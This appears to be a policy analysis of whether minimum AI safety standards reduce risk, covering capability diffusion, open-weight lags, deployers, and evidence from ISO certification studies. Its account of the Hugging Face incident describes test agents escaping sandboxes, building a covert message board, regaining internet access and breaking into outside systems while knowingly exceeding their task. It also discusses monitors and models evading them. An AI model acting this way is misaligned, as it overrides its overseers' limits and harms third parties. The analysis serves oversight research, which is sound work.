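How much of the risk followers carry also depends on when they acquire a dangerous capability. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explained why leaders usually get there first and why others tend to follow. They start from the money a developer spends on compute, the computation used for training. Better chips turn each dollar into more operations, and better algorithms turn each operation into more performance. If *i* is the investment, *f*ₕ describes the hardware and *f*ₐ the algorithms, then performance is

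*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)).

As both functions improve over time, reaching any fixed level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and his co-authors call this the access effect. Any fixed budget also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect. The biggest spenders benefit from that too, so they keep moving ahead.

The developer with the largest budget is the first to reach the level of performance that a given dangerous capability requires, while the others improve but still fall short. Later a company with a moderate budget reaches the same level, and eventually an individual can. By then the first developer has newer capabilities that nobody else has.

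The cost of training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, halving about every six months. At that rate, a developer with half the leader's budget would match the leader six months later, and one with a tenth of the budget would do so after about 21 months. The delay is the halving time multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the budgets. Image classifiers are a poor guide to the exact pace for today's models, but the calculation shows how even a large difference in budget can mean a fairly short delay.

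Followers also have shortcuts. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can use its capabilities immediately without paying to train it. A thief who steals weights gets the same advantage. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and reproduce their abilities. Other trends make it harder for followers to catch up. Pilz and colleagues note that leaders have increased their spending faster than others and have become reluctant to publish their algorithmic discoveries.

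Their account allows for dangerous capabilities that first appear outside the leading developers. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-3, a language model from the same year. Similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. A small laboratory might build such a tool before any leading developer did, in which case a floor would matter as soon as the capability existed.

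For loss of control, the same reasoning weakens the idea that a leader's caution is enough. Even if a leading developer correctly judges that its new model is uncontrollable and never deploys it, the cost of building such a model keeps falling, so the risk that somebody eventually builds one grows. The leader's caution gives other people time, but they need to use it well. Pilz and colleagues suggest, for example, that leaders could use their better models to find and repair software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This may not work in biology, because even a better model may fail to find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker one designed.

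### The length of the delay

Most measurements of this delay compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index of general capability with a fixed scale and counted the days since a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

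This method probably underestimates the delay, since the leading laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. This error hardly matters for judging misuse by outsiders, who couldn't use those private models. It matters more for loss of control, which could happen inside a laboratory before any release.

Other measures of general ability give similar or longer delays. Epoch AI put the average at four months for the first part of 2026, and Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) calculated 4.4 months from the length of the tasks models could handle. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the secret tests may well be the better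 guide.

Hacking deserves separate attention because much of the current concern about misuse is about it. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on Epoch AI's index of cyber capability and found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the same gap on hacking tasks. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. The upper end of the range came from simulated attacks on whole networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert around 20 hours. AISI regards the network results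 as weaker evidence because it had fewer simulations and none had active defenders. AISI's later *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that an open-weight model from the autumn performed comparably to a closed model from June, and AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held.

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party are more alarmed. They argue that nobody can still assume Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. Their evidence is that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That five-month gap is within AISI's range and only slightly shorter than Epoch AI's estimate. The committees' doubt that such a delay is safe is better supported. In a study in Epoch AI's research collection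 *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

To add these delays to the worked example, suppose the leader develops a new capability that carries a 2 per cent annual chance of harm, and each of the three followers adds 1 per cent a year once it has caught up. The followers' share of the risk from that capability is zero before they catch up and 60 per cent afterwards. If they take three months to catch up, they account for 53 per cent of the risk over the first year, and if they take ten months, they account for 20 per cent. Over two years, the shares are 57 and 47 per cent. Uncertainty about the delay therefore matters a great deal for the newest capabilities but rather little for older ones.

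The followers' share of the risk could grow further if they release their weights. A leader that finds a new kind of misuse can add monitoring, ban users or withdraw the model, but AISI explains that an open-weight developer permanently loses these options on release. A standard could reduce this part of the risk only if it affected the decision to publish the weights.

### Deployers and the models they share

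Deployers seldom create a dangerous capability, but they decide how many people an ordinary fault can affect. The two House committees examined three American companies that use Chinese open-weight models: Airbnb, the food-delivery firm DoorDash, and Anysphere, maker of the programming tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists customer assistance, coding and taking inventory among the uses. At Airbnb, an assistant built on Alibaba's Qwen models handles roughly 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

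At that volume, Airbnb's assistant would make about 290 serious errors a year if one interaction in 100,000 went seriously wrong, a hypothetical rate. Most of these errors would probably lose someone money or a place to stay, far short of a catastrophe. Deployers could therefore account for most AI failures but only a small share of the gravest risk. The committees chose their three companies as illustrations and did not measure how often anything went wrong, so their report provides little evidence about the size of either share.

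There is good reason to doubt that deployers' failures are independent. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product that other companies buy. Each copy keeps much of the original's behaviour but no record of where it came from. If 1,000 deployers each have a 0.1 per cent chance of a serious failure in a year, and their failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 63 per cent. If they all rely on the same flawed model and can only fail together, that chance falls to 0.1 per cent. The average is one failure a year in both cases, but simultaneous failures are much harder to cope with because customers of a failed service would have no working alternative.

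A standard that asked each deployer to test its own system would reduce the scattered failures. It would do less about a shared flaw if every deployer ran similar tests and missed it. One of the committees' 12 recommendations is an AI bill of materials, a list of the models and other components inside a product. A deployer that learned of a flaw in one model could use its list to check whether it was running a copy of that model. A small company could keep such a list without AI safety experts, provided its suppliers told it what they had sold.

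## Weighing the reply that the leaders set frontier risk

Until followers catch up, all the risk from a new capability comes from a leading developer. The main reply to the floor argument is that if the worst failures happen during this period, better practice among the followers will come too late to prevent them.

### The reply in steps

The reply starts from the point that the leaders usually reach a new capability first, and so are also the first to face its hazards.

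At that point nobody has agreed how to handle those hazards. A standard records what experts already accept, and they have accepted very little about loss of control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish alignment scores, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from advanced AI, thinks the industry will probably need shared, internationally enforced technical standards for loss of control, but that it lacks the "basic prerequisites" for discussing them.

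Leading developers also use their models internally before releasing them. An AI agent inside the company may write code and run experiments close to the model weights and the systems that train the next model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers how misalignment (unintended aims in a model) could lead to catastrophe. For most kinds of misalignment it examines, Anthropic judges catastrophic harm from customers' use unlikely compared with harm from its own internal use.

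Companies start using a model internally before anyone has much experience with it. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed in March that one Claude model posed little risk, partly because the public had used it for weeks without a major incident. An unreleased model has no such record. Outside scrutiny of internal use has only just begun. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, covering the agents they were using internally.

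Written rules are limited here too. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that the compliance framework supplementing Anthropic's main safety framework has no binding terms on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework by saying the company needs flexibility.

The last step in the argument is that if a leader's model causes an irreversible catastrophe, it no longer matters how carefully a follower would have handled the same capability six months later.

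A leader could fail irreversibly before anyone catches up, but this reduces the floor's value only in proportion to the chance of that failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance is 10 per cent, and that if the leader gets through safely, the followers add a 5 per cent risk of their own. If the leader were certain to get through, a standard that halved the followers' risk would prevent 2.5 percentage points of risk. With a 90 per cent chance of getting through, the standard prevents 0.9 × 2.5, or 2.25 points, which is a tenth less. The sceptics' stronger argument is that the leader's 10 per cent remains whatever the followers do. For that argument to work, they need to believe that the leader's risk is large compared with the followers', and not only that it comes first.

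### The sceptic under the forum post

A commenter on the 2022 forum post by O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung was harsher, suspecting that a developer would have to go beyond any standard to be safe and that working through a standard's subsections would only distract it. The commenter added that standards might slow the most responsible developers and let one that ignored them be the first to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

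The two complaints are hard to reconcile if the standard requires nothing new of the leading developers. It could distract them with paperwork, but it could hardly slow them much. To slow them much, it would have to require something they do not already do, which might also make them safer.

The commenter later accepted that standards could help with security, a more routine problem, but still expected them to distract from alignment. Another reader hoped that standards could make it harder for an AI agent to escape human control, for instance by regulating its access to the internet. Four years later, agents at OpenAI got onto the internet when they were not supposed to.

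### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for others to download. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into its systems without being told to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's own account. Two METR staff, including Cotra, and a contractor for Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour separately for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

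OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack. Most of the trouble came from a research model that it never intended to release. Many copies of the model worked on separate tasks in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet and out of contact with one another. But the sandboxes could reach a shared service for installing software. During training in May, agents began leaving each other messages there and found a way through it to the internet.

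One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. When the agents' activity crashed the shared service on 4 July, the leaders who dealt with this next warning still did not know that the agents had built a message board. OpenAI's security staff rebuilt the service and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had restored the message board and their internet access. Over the next few days they used previously unknown software flaws and login credentials they had found exposed online to get into Hugging Face and take a limited amount of private data.

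Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm only on 19 July, after the agents had also broken into part of OpenAI's network.

The agents were trying to pass a test, but the break-in did not raise their scores. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that came up on the message board were among those 198. Some agents noted that they were probably exceeding their assignment and carried on, while others refused to take part.

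The case fits the sceptics' account closely. During internal use, a leading developer's unreleased model did something new that no standards committee had considered. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control.

OpenAI said it would isolate its sandboxes better and monitor the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also promised to clarify who can stop a run and to train models to give up safely on impossible tasks and distrust unauthorised instructions. It had paused one kind of training on its latest models, and in late August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, welcomed the practical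 steps but found little reflection on how OpenAI makes decisions or on its safety culture.

### Whether a baseline would have prevented it

OpenAI's remedies range from routine management to open research, so a baseline could have included some of them before July 2026 and not others.

| Measure | How settled it was | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Passing warning signs to someone who can stop the work | Ordinary incident management | Large, since about six weeks passed between the first sighting and the break-in |
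| Keeping untrusted software off the internet | Ordinary security practice | Uncertain, since OpenAI had tested its sandbox and the agents escaped through unknown flaws |
| Monitoring agents' reasoning during internal tests | OpenAI already did this for many training runs and most internal coding work | Large, by OpenAI's estimate |
| Training agents to abandon impossible tasks and distrust other agents' instructions | Open research | Unknown |

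The first measure is the best candidate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports the delay in its headline, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals should have triggered a faster response. Developers don't need a theory of alignment to tell staff whom to call when a supposedly isolated program reaches the internet.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI improved its monitors with hindsight from this incident. OpenAI also found that agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT. Developers can't use all such safeguards in every test, because testing is partly meant to show what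 a model can do without them. But monitoring and isolation need not interfere with the measurement.

A weakly worded standard would have changed nothing. OpenAI had a tested sandbox, and it describes its new response procedures as improvements to an existing plan. An auditor who asked only whether these existed would probably have passed the company. To make a difference, the standard would have had to cover internal tests explicitly, and someone would have had to check that a warning seen by one team reached the people with authority to act on it. So a baseline of familiar practices might well have stopped the break-in, but only if it came with an audit of what staff actually did.

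### METR's review of Anthropic's risk claim

People could contain the Hugging Face incident, but sceptics worry more about a failure that no one could contain. METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic is the best public evidence on how well a leading developer can rule out such a failure.

In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as "low". The previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a cybersecurity blog. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that shows up across all situations. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Its argument about severe misalignment therefore depends more on the models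 not having it than on the safeguards catching it.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk in July was probably low. Their main reason was that the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

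The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the deeper access that the company has since given some evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

Their reason for agreeing is that the model is too weak to be dangerous. That gives little assurance about a stronger successor, and leading developers release stronger models every few months. This supports the sceptics' claim that the leaders' own conduct matters most.

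If a baseline standard had required Anthropic to assess the risk and publish the result, the company would have complied by publishing the same 186 pages. Nobody could have complied with a requirement to reliably rule out misalignment, because no method for doing so exists. But companies in many industries know how to check that a monitoring system covers what it is supposed to cover, and a standard could require an outsider to do it. That might have exposed the weak monitoring sooner, though it would not have settled whether the models were misaligned.

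### How defenders answer

Defenders of the floor argument can accept most of this and still reply that only a leader has the capability for a short time. Followers have recently caught up on hacking within four to seven months. OpenAI warns that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon be able to do what its agents did at Hugging Face. A developer with worse isolation and no monitoring could then repeat the accident, perhaps without reporting it publicly.

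Other developers could therefore base their minimum safeguards on the leader's mistake, but a standards committee that began work after the incident would publish well after the followers had caught up. The case for consensus standards is stronger for general rules that a committee can write in advance. For example, "apply the same monitoring to internal tests as to customers' use" does not depend on which capability arrives next. Detailed methods are harder to share because, as Cotra notes, competitors learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents, which seldom contain enough for another company to copy a method.

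Defenders can also point to hazards that follow the weakest-link rule, chiefly misuse and the theft of model weights, where the risk depends on the developer with the worst safeguards. But while only one developer has a capability, the risk depends on that developer's safeguards, and the followers' practices make no difference yet.

The best-supported answer is that the leaders fail at ordinary practice too. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews lapses that Anthropic disclosed in August. In one, agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. In another, Anthropic trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. According to the cybersecurity blog, a gap in the classifiers meant to block help with biological and chemical weapons also lasted eleven months before Anthropic noticed it.

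These are faults of coverage and checking at a company that knew what it was supposed to do. They also don't seem limited to one firm. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says that Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly through luck. Benton was about to join METR and wanted stronger outside accountability, so this is an informed opinion from someone with a position to defend, but the disclosed lapses make it plausible.

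This last answer changes the defenders' claim. They began by defending a standard that requires nothing new of the leaders. If the leaders do not reliably follow their own policies, the same standard requires them to change a good deal in practice, and it can reduce the risk from them as well as from other developers. But defenders then need auditors who can find an unmonitored agent inside a secretive company, which is much harder than checking that a policy exists.

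### Where the reply succeeds

The reply combines the claims that a leader's conduct decides the outcome and that there is no settled practice to write into a standard. It defeats the case for a floor only where both are true.

| Hazard | Does a leader's conduct decide the outcome? | Is there settled practice to write down? | Does the reply succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible loss of control | Yes, until followers catch up | Very little | Mostly |
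| Loss of control that people can contain | Yes, until followers catch up | Some | In part |
| AI research that outruns oversight | Mostly | No | Yes |
| Theft of the newest model weights | Yes | A good deal | No |
| Misuse by outsiders | Only during the leader's head start | Some | Only during the head start |
| Everyday failures at deployers | No | A good deal | No |

Only the leading developers hold the weights of their newest models, so better security at other companies can't protect those weights from theft. But information security is a mature field with well-known practices, and even the leaders have not shown that they follow all of them. A standard that held them to those practices could reduce the risk of theft. Even the sceptic who commented on the forum post thought this part of the problem was suitable for standards.

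AI research that AI systems largely carry out themselves is at the other extreme. The fear is that a leading developer's models will speed up the development of their successors until people can no longer keep track. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed in November that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Better practice at followers would do almost nothing to reduce this risk. A standards committee would also struggle to write a useful rule, because it could not see the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative, saying it could help other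 developers go faster.

Sceptics care most about irreversible loss of control, and they are largely right about it. A baseline could still require isolation, monitoring and a named person who can stop a run, which might catch an early escape attempt while people can still contain it. These measures offer much less protection against a model that understands the monitoring and can avoid it. Until researchers can tell whether a model is misaligned, a standard could only require developers to look for misalignment, using methods that METR does not trust to find it.

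## Testing whether certification changes what firms do

Even where experts agree on good practice, a standard reduces risk only if firms behave differently after they adopt it. AI standards are too new for anyone to have tested this properly, but researchers have long studied older management standards, which cover how firms organise their work on quality, pollution or workplace safety. A firm that wants a certificate pays an outside auditor to check that it meets the standard.

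### Separating better firms from better conduct

Certified firms often have better records than others. *Enhancing OSH Performance* used data from 100 organisations and found that those certified to ISO 45001, the international standard for managing workplace safety, had lower injury rates and fewer deaths than those without a certificate. The standard may have made these organisations safer (a treatment effect), or safer organisations may have been more likely to seek the certificate (a selection effect). Comparing certified with uncertified firms is not enough to distinguish these effects.

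A certificate can be accurate without changing what firms do. King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005), in *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, explain this with an argument that the economist Michael Spence made about college diplomas. If studying is harder for less productive people, and employers pay graduates just enough to make college worthwhile only for more productive people, a diploma identifies productive workers even if college taught them nothing. In the same way, a certificate could reliably identify clean factories without making any factory cleaner. Customers might find that certificate useful, but it would not raise the floor.

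To separate the two effects, researchers need to know how the firms performed before they certified and how comparable firms performed without a certificate. As a made-up example, suppose a group of factories certifies and its yearly injuries per 100 workers fall from 6 to 4.

| Factories | Injuries before | Injuries after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| All uncertified | 10 | 8 | −2 |
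| Uncertified, matched to the certified ones | 6 | 5 | −1 |

If injuries fall from 6 to 4 at certified factories and from 10 to 8 at the rest, comparing the two groups is misleading. They were different to begin with, and a factory with 10 injuries may have more easy improvements left to make. Someone selling the standard could use the same figures to argue that certification halves injuries, while a sceptic could argue that it achieved nothing because both groups improved by 2. It would be fairer to compare the certified factories with uncertified ones of the same size and industry that also started at 6.

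The estimated treatment effect is the change among the certified factories minus the change among their matches: (4 − 6) − (5 − 6) = −1. Without the certificate, the certified factories would probably have had 5 injuries instead of 4, so certification prevented a fifth of them. The gap between the certified factories and all the others is 4 injuries, but only 1 comes from certification, and the other 3 come from existing differences between the factories that chose to certify and the rest.

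Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works only if the matched groups would have changed by the same amount without the certificate. If the certified factories also hired better safety managers that year, the estimated effect of the certificate would include the effect of those managers. Matching on past injuries guards against another error. A factory might certify because it has just had an unusually bad year, and its injuries would probably fall the next year anyway.

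### Injuries, survival and pollution

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, applied this method to OHSAS 18001, the forerunner of ISO 45001. They combined records from some of the world's largest certifiers with the injury figures that American workplaces reported to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics between 1995 and 2016. They estimated how likely each workplace was to certify, given its known characteristics, and compared certified workplaces with uncertified ones that had been about equally likely to do so. They found that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20 per cent, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24 per cent.

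They also found that safer workplaces were more likely to certify. Martin Cottam, who chairs ISO's committee on workplace safety, gave estimates of this selection effect from an early version of the study in *ISO 45001* (2022), a podcast by the certifier LRQA. Each additional injury or illness was associated with 21 per cent lower odds that a workplace would certify within two years, or 36 per cent lower if the case was severe enough to keep someone off work. If the 21 per cent reduction applies to each further case, a workplace with five more cases than a similar one has less than a third of the other's odds of certifying (0.79⁵ ≈ 0.31).

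Ten certifiers supplied about 1,300 certifications, but BSI's *Prioritizing people* reports that the researchers focused on roughly 300 certified workplaces. Cottam noted that the estimate for the most severe injuries was imprecise and that the study does not show what the firms did differently. Employers also reported their own injuries, and a newly certified firm has some reason to underreport them. Bureau Veritas, a certification company, wrote in *Harvard study shows health & safety management systems make for a safer workplace* (2022) that the research "eliminates all doubt". No observational study can do that, but this one is good evidence that a certificate of this kind can change conduct.

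*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied the quality management standard ISO 9001 in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Adopters were far less likely than their matches to go out of business. Among the survivors, adopters' sales, employment and pay grew faster, and their injury rates fell slightly, though their total injury costs did not. But a company that expects to grow may get a certificate because its new customers want one. The expected growth would then explain both the certificate and the survival, and matching on past records might not reveal it. The results are also weak evidence about laggards, because a company can stay in business while harming other people.

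Pollution is closer to the AI case, since outsiders bear most of the harm. In *Covenants with weak swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) examined more than 3,000 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act. Some were certified to ISO 14001, an environmental management standard with limited monitoring and punishment (the "weak sword"). The certified facilities reduced their emissions more than the others, even after accounting for past emissions and compliance.

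A companion study, Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, gives a clearer idea of the size of the effect, though it measures legal compliance rather than emissions. The sample was 3,709 facilities, 151 of them certified by the end of 2001. Potoski and Prakash compared how long facilities broke air pollution rules in 2000 and 2001, controlling for their 1995 and 1996 records and for the factors that led facilities to join. They estimated that certification reduced the time out of compliance by about seven percentage points, or 25 days a year.

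However, certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4 per cent of the time on average and uncertified ones 12.5 per cent, a difference of only four days a year. Most of the estimated benefit therefore comes from the statistical adjustments for differences between the two groups. Several other versions of the model also showed a benefit, which is stronger evidence that certification helps than of how much it helps.

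Other studies of ISO 14001 have produced conflicting findings on whether it works at all. Nemati, Zheng and Hu (2019), in *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance*, list 18 earlier studies. Twelve found that certification improved environmental performance and six did not, including King and colleagues' study of American manufacturers. The studies measured outcomes as different as recycling and cement dust, so the count is weak evidence either way. Nawrocka and Parker (2009) reviewed 23 studies and also found mixed results.

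Some of the disagreement may come from differences in national law. *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law* (Potoski and Prakash, 2014) found that the effect of ISO 14001 on pollution depends on how strict a country's own regulations are. In their earlier work on the United States, Potoski and Prakash had cautioned that the standard might not be effective where the law was weaker.

### Whether the worst performers improved

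These average effects could come entirely from decent firms improving slightly, but the floor argument works only if the worst firms join and then improve.

In Potoski and Prakash's American sample, the facilities with the most room to improve were among the least likely to certify. Those that had broken air pollution rules throughout 1995 and 1996 had about a 1 per cent chance of certifying, the same as those with perfect records. The chance was nearly 2 per cent for facilities that had broken the rules about half the time. Potoski and Prakash suggest that this middle group had the most to gain from a better reputation. Facilities with perfect records may already have had a good one, while the worst offenders may have thought certification would cost more than it was worth.

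Facilities with past violations that did join seem to have improved at least as much as the others. Potoski and Prakash estimated that joining reduced time out of compliance by 7.7 percentage points in the full sample and by 6.5 points among facilities with perfect past records. They infer that facilities with past violations improved more. But the full-sample estimate had a standard error of 3.4 points, so the 1.2-point difference could easily be due to chance.

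Nemati and colleagues tested whether the effect of certification depends on how much a factory pollutes, using 678 American factories that made vehicles, aircraft and other transport equipment in 2013. The effect was statistically significant only among the top tenth of polluters, where certification was associated with about 27 per cent lower toxic releases, with a plausible range of 22 to 99 per cent. The estimated reductions for cleaner factories were larger, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The study therefore doesn't show that the dirtiest factories, the floor in this case, improved more than the rest.

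It also has only 37 factories with ISO 14001 certificates and a single year of data, so it has no record of those factories before certification. Nemati and colleagues tried to remove the selection effect by using ISO 9001 certificates to predict which factories would have ISO 14001. This works only if ISO 9001 has no other connection with pollution. Levine and Toffel's results cast some doubt on that assumption, because ISO 9001 adopters differed from their matches in ways that had little to do with product quality.

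Weaker firms are sometimes the first to certify. Cottam mentions two smaller Spanish studies in which firms that chose a workplace-safety certificate had worse injury records than those that did not. Outside pressure may help explain why some weaker firms join. Facilities inspected more often by the government were more likely to adopt ISO 14001, although the probability rose only from 1.9 per cent for a lightly inspected facility to 2.6 per cent for a heavily inspected one.

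In the 1990s, 14 American states went further and made plants follow management rules for toxic chemicals. *Are management-based regulations effective?* uses data from just over 31,000 plants to compare those under such rules with the rest. Plants under the rules reduced their toxic releases more and did more to prevent pollution at its source. Since the states decided who took part, this result does not depend on well-run plants volunteering. It suggests that better management can reduce harm even at firms that would not have chosen it, though a voluntary standard would let those firms decline.

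### Certificates without compliance

A firm can prepare carefully for an audit and ignore the standard for the rest of the year. Following the procedures every day costs more and earns the same certificate. The environmental performance of ISO 14001-certified facilities depends partly on how well they implement the standard, so a certificate alone is an unreliable sign of how a facility operates.

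How much certification changes what a firm does can depend on what its customers do after they ask for the certificate. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied certified firms in China and found that they chose how fully to comply based on what customers wanted, how closely customers monitored them, what penalties they expected from customers, and their own capabilities. If a bank requires its AI supplier to hold a certificate but never asks for test results, the supplier may do little beyond getting certified.

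Audits should catch some of this. Regulators and plant managers repeatedly told Potoski and Prakash that outside audits helped prevent deliberate shirking. But ISO 14001 does not require a facility to show that its compliance has improved, and the facility chooses its own certifier, so a certifier much stricter than its competitors may lose customers.

Government inspections are a useful comparison because firms cannot choose the inspector. ISHN's *Study* (2012) describes research by Levine, Toffel and Johnson on random workplace inspections in California. Choosing firms at random removes the selection effect more reliably than matching can. According to *OSHA Inspections* (2012), injury rates fell 9.4 per cent at inspected firms compared with uninspected ones, and medical costs and lost wages fell 26 per cent.

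The 9.4 per cent reduction is less than half the 20 per cent that Viswanathan and colleagues found for OHSAS 18001. A management system that operates all year might well prevent more injuries than one inspection. Some of the 20 per cent may also be a selection effect that matching did not remove. The experiment cannot settle this, because an inspector enforces the law, while a certifier can only refuse or withdraw a certificate.

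### What carries over to ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the certifiable management standard for AI. It covers organisations that develop, provide or use AI systems, so a leading developer and a hospital could both adopt it. An adopter must write an AI policy, assign clear responsibilities, assess the risks of its systems and decide how to deal with them. It must also assess how its systems could affect individuals and society. It must then monitor the results, audit itself, have senior managers review the findings, and correct what went wrong.

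An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality, testing, event logs, reporting of concerns and dealings with suppliers. The organisation compares its own measures with this list and must justify leaving out any control.

This is much the same cycle as in ISO 14001 and OHSAS 18001, and it has the same main limitation. ISO/IEC 42001 specifies how to manage risk but does not require a system to achieve any particular result. It sets no minimum share of jailbreaks that a model must resist and no level of danger at which a developer must stop. The organisation chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk and which activities the certificate will cover. A developer could certify the chatbot it sells and leave out the agents its researchers use internally, which is where the Hugging Face incident began.

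The standard would still require some laggards to do something new. xAI, whose test results led to no visible action, would have to decide what to do about the risks it found. But a company whose leaders dismiss catastrophic risk, as Mistral's sometimes do, could probably record that judgement in its risk assessment and get the certificate anyway.

The older evidence applies best to deployers. Many of them may not know what good practice is, and Potoski and Prakash thought management systems help most with failures caused by this kind of ignorance, because they direct attention to the causes. Deployers' everyday failures are also fairly easy to count. A company can record how often its chatbot gives customers wrong information, change its procedures, and see whether the number falls.

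Researchers can measure whether certification reduces workplace injuries, but AI catastrophes are too rare for the same test. Suppose 300 certified workplaces would normally have five injuries each in a year, or 1,500 in total. A 20 per cent reduction would mean 300 fewer injuries, which researchers could easily detect because random variation from year to year would typically be about 40. Now suppose 50 AI developers each have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that none of them causes one over a decade is 61 per cent. If certification reduced each developer's risk by 20 per cent, that chance would rise to 67 per cent. A decade without a catastrophe would be the most likely outcome either way, so researchers would learn almost nothing from it about whether the standard worked.

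This is a problem for developers as well as researchers. A factory that follows a management standard learns from its injury figures which precautions are worth keeping. A developer trying to prevent loss of control has no such figures, and could go through the cycle every year without finding out that its precautions were useless.

Developers can instead track less serious events, such as successful jailbreaks or agents running without monitoring, and the hours between a warning and a decision to stop a run. These are useful measures of misuse safeguards and ordinary management, but a weaker guide to the worst outcomes, because the precautions that prevent common failures may not prevent rare ones. Even for workplace injuries, where the data are much better, the OHSAS 18001 study could not precisely measure certification's effect on the most severe cases.

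Another difficulty is that certifiers usually return once a year, while leading developers release new models every few months. An auditor may therefore arrive after the company has replaced the system that most needed checking. A bank that uses the same fraud-detection software for several years is more like the factories in the older studies.

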